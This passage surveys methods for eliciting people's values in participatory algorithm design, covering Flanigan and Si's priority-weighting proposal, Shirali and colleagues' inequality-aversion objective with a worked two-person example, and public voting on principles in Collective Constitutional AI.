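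Flanigan and Si accept this risk. They doubt that people have exact scores for every possible rule, and argue that a rough version of someone's real priorities is better than a precise model that omits those priorities. The program could also keep both translations and ask about them only if they lead to different decisions. In the kidney example, the researcher could describe the two targets and ask which one the participant meant.

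They also consider it reasonable to assume that people will mention their most important priorities first. There is some reason to doubt this. In the hiring experiments, people who chose one employee said they had thought less about diversity than people who chose several. Someone who has just answered ten questions about individual patients may not think to mention the overall pattern. It might help to ask for priorities before the comparisons, or to show participants a rule's overall results and ask what they think is wrong with it.

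The procedure's other advantage is that participants could inspect the resulting model, because it would consist of priorities they had named themselves, with a weight on each. Nobody has yet tested the full procedure on people.

### When stated reasons and choices disagree

The reasons people give may not match their choices. A participant in a survey on energy policy might choose the cheapest plan and then give protecting the landscape as the reason. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) presents a method that uses both choices and written reasons to estimate how important different values are to each person. The method also uses inconsistencies between the two to decide where to ask for more information.

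Flanigan and Si describe this line of work as giving each value a short label, such as "cost-effectiveness", and ranking the values by importance. People choose among a small number of policy options, so they don't have to guess how a rule will treat other cases. But a ranked list of labels can't show that someone feels torn between two values, because adding up the values always produces an answer.

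When a person's case-by-case answers conflict with their written principles, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. In the food project, one participant trusted her answers and another trusted his principles, so a program that always favoured answers, or always favoured principles, would have been wrong about one of them.

Numbers are harder to state than reasons. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose that people who are dividing resources should help choose the objective as well as say which items they want. Their main example is inequality. Each person reports how much they dislike having less than others, α, and how much they dislike having more, β. The program then maximises the total of

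own benefit − α × (average shortfall compared with others) − β × (average lead over others).

Suppose two people share two divisible goods. The first person values only the first good, at 1. The second values the first good at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. If the program maximises total benefit, the first person gets the first good and the second person gets the second, with benefits of 1 and 0.1. If both people set α and β to 0.2, the program gives the second person enough of the first good that both have a benefit of 0.53. Total benefit falls from 1.10 to 1.05, but the total adjusted for their dislike of inequality rises from 0.74 to 1.05.

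Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in total benefit is at most proportional to how strongly people dislike inequality, however many people there are. But the first person's benefit nearly halves in this example, and with n people, someone's benefit can fall to almost 1/n of what it was.

This result is theoretical and assumes that people can report α and β. The interviews about cancer classifiers suggest that many can't, since none of the ten participants could confidently say how much worse one error was than the other. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead estimate α and β from simpler answers, such as partial rankings.

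### Voting on written principles

Language models have too many possible uses for anyone to list all the outcomes. The public can instead vote on written principles that developers use to guide the model, as in Collective Constitutional AI (2024) by Saffron Huang and colleagues. A voter can support a principle about the model's whole behaviour, such as being politically even-handed, without having to express it by choosing between two responses.

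But separate votes on principles have a similar problem to local comparisons. A vote shows whether someone supports a principle, but not what they would give up for it. Someone may support both "protect people's privacy" and "answer questions fully", but their votes don't show what they want the model to do when a full answer would expose private information.

Majority support for each principle can also be misleading when the principles work as a set. If 60 per cent of voters support one principle and 60 per cent support another, as few as 20 per cent may support both. With ten principles that each have 95 per cent support, as few as half of voters may support all ten. A voter may also want one principle only if another is on the list. For example, they may want the model to refuse risky requests only if it also has to explain its refusals.

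Flanigan and Si propose that participants in such processes submit their priorities and answer a few questions about their relative importance, instead of only voting. A language model would help people put their priorities into words, but a separate model that each person can check would hold their priorities and weights. A group could then see which priorities its members really disagree about, and where some members don't mind either way. Researchers have not yet tested this proposal either. It would require more work from each participant than voting does, and someone would still have to decide how to combine the results.
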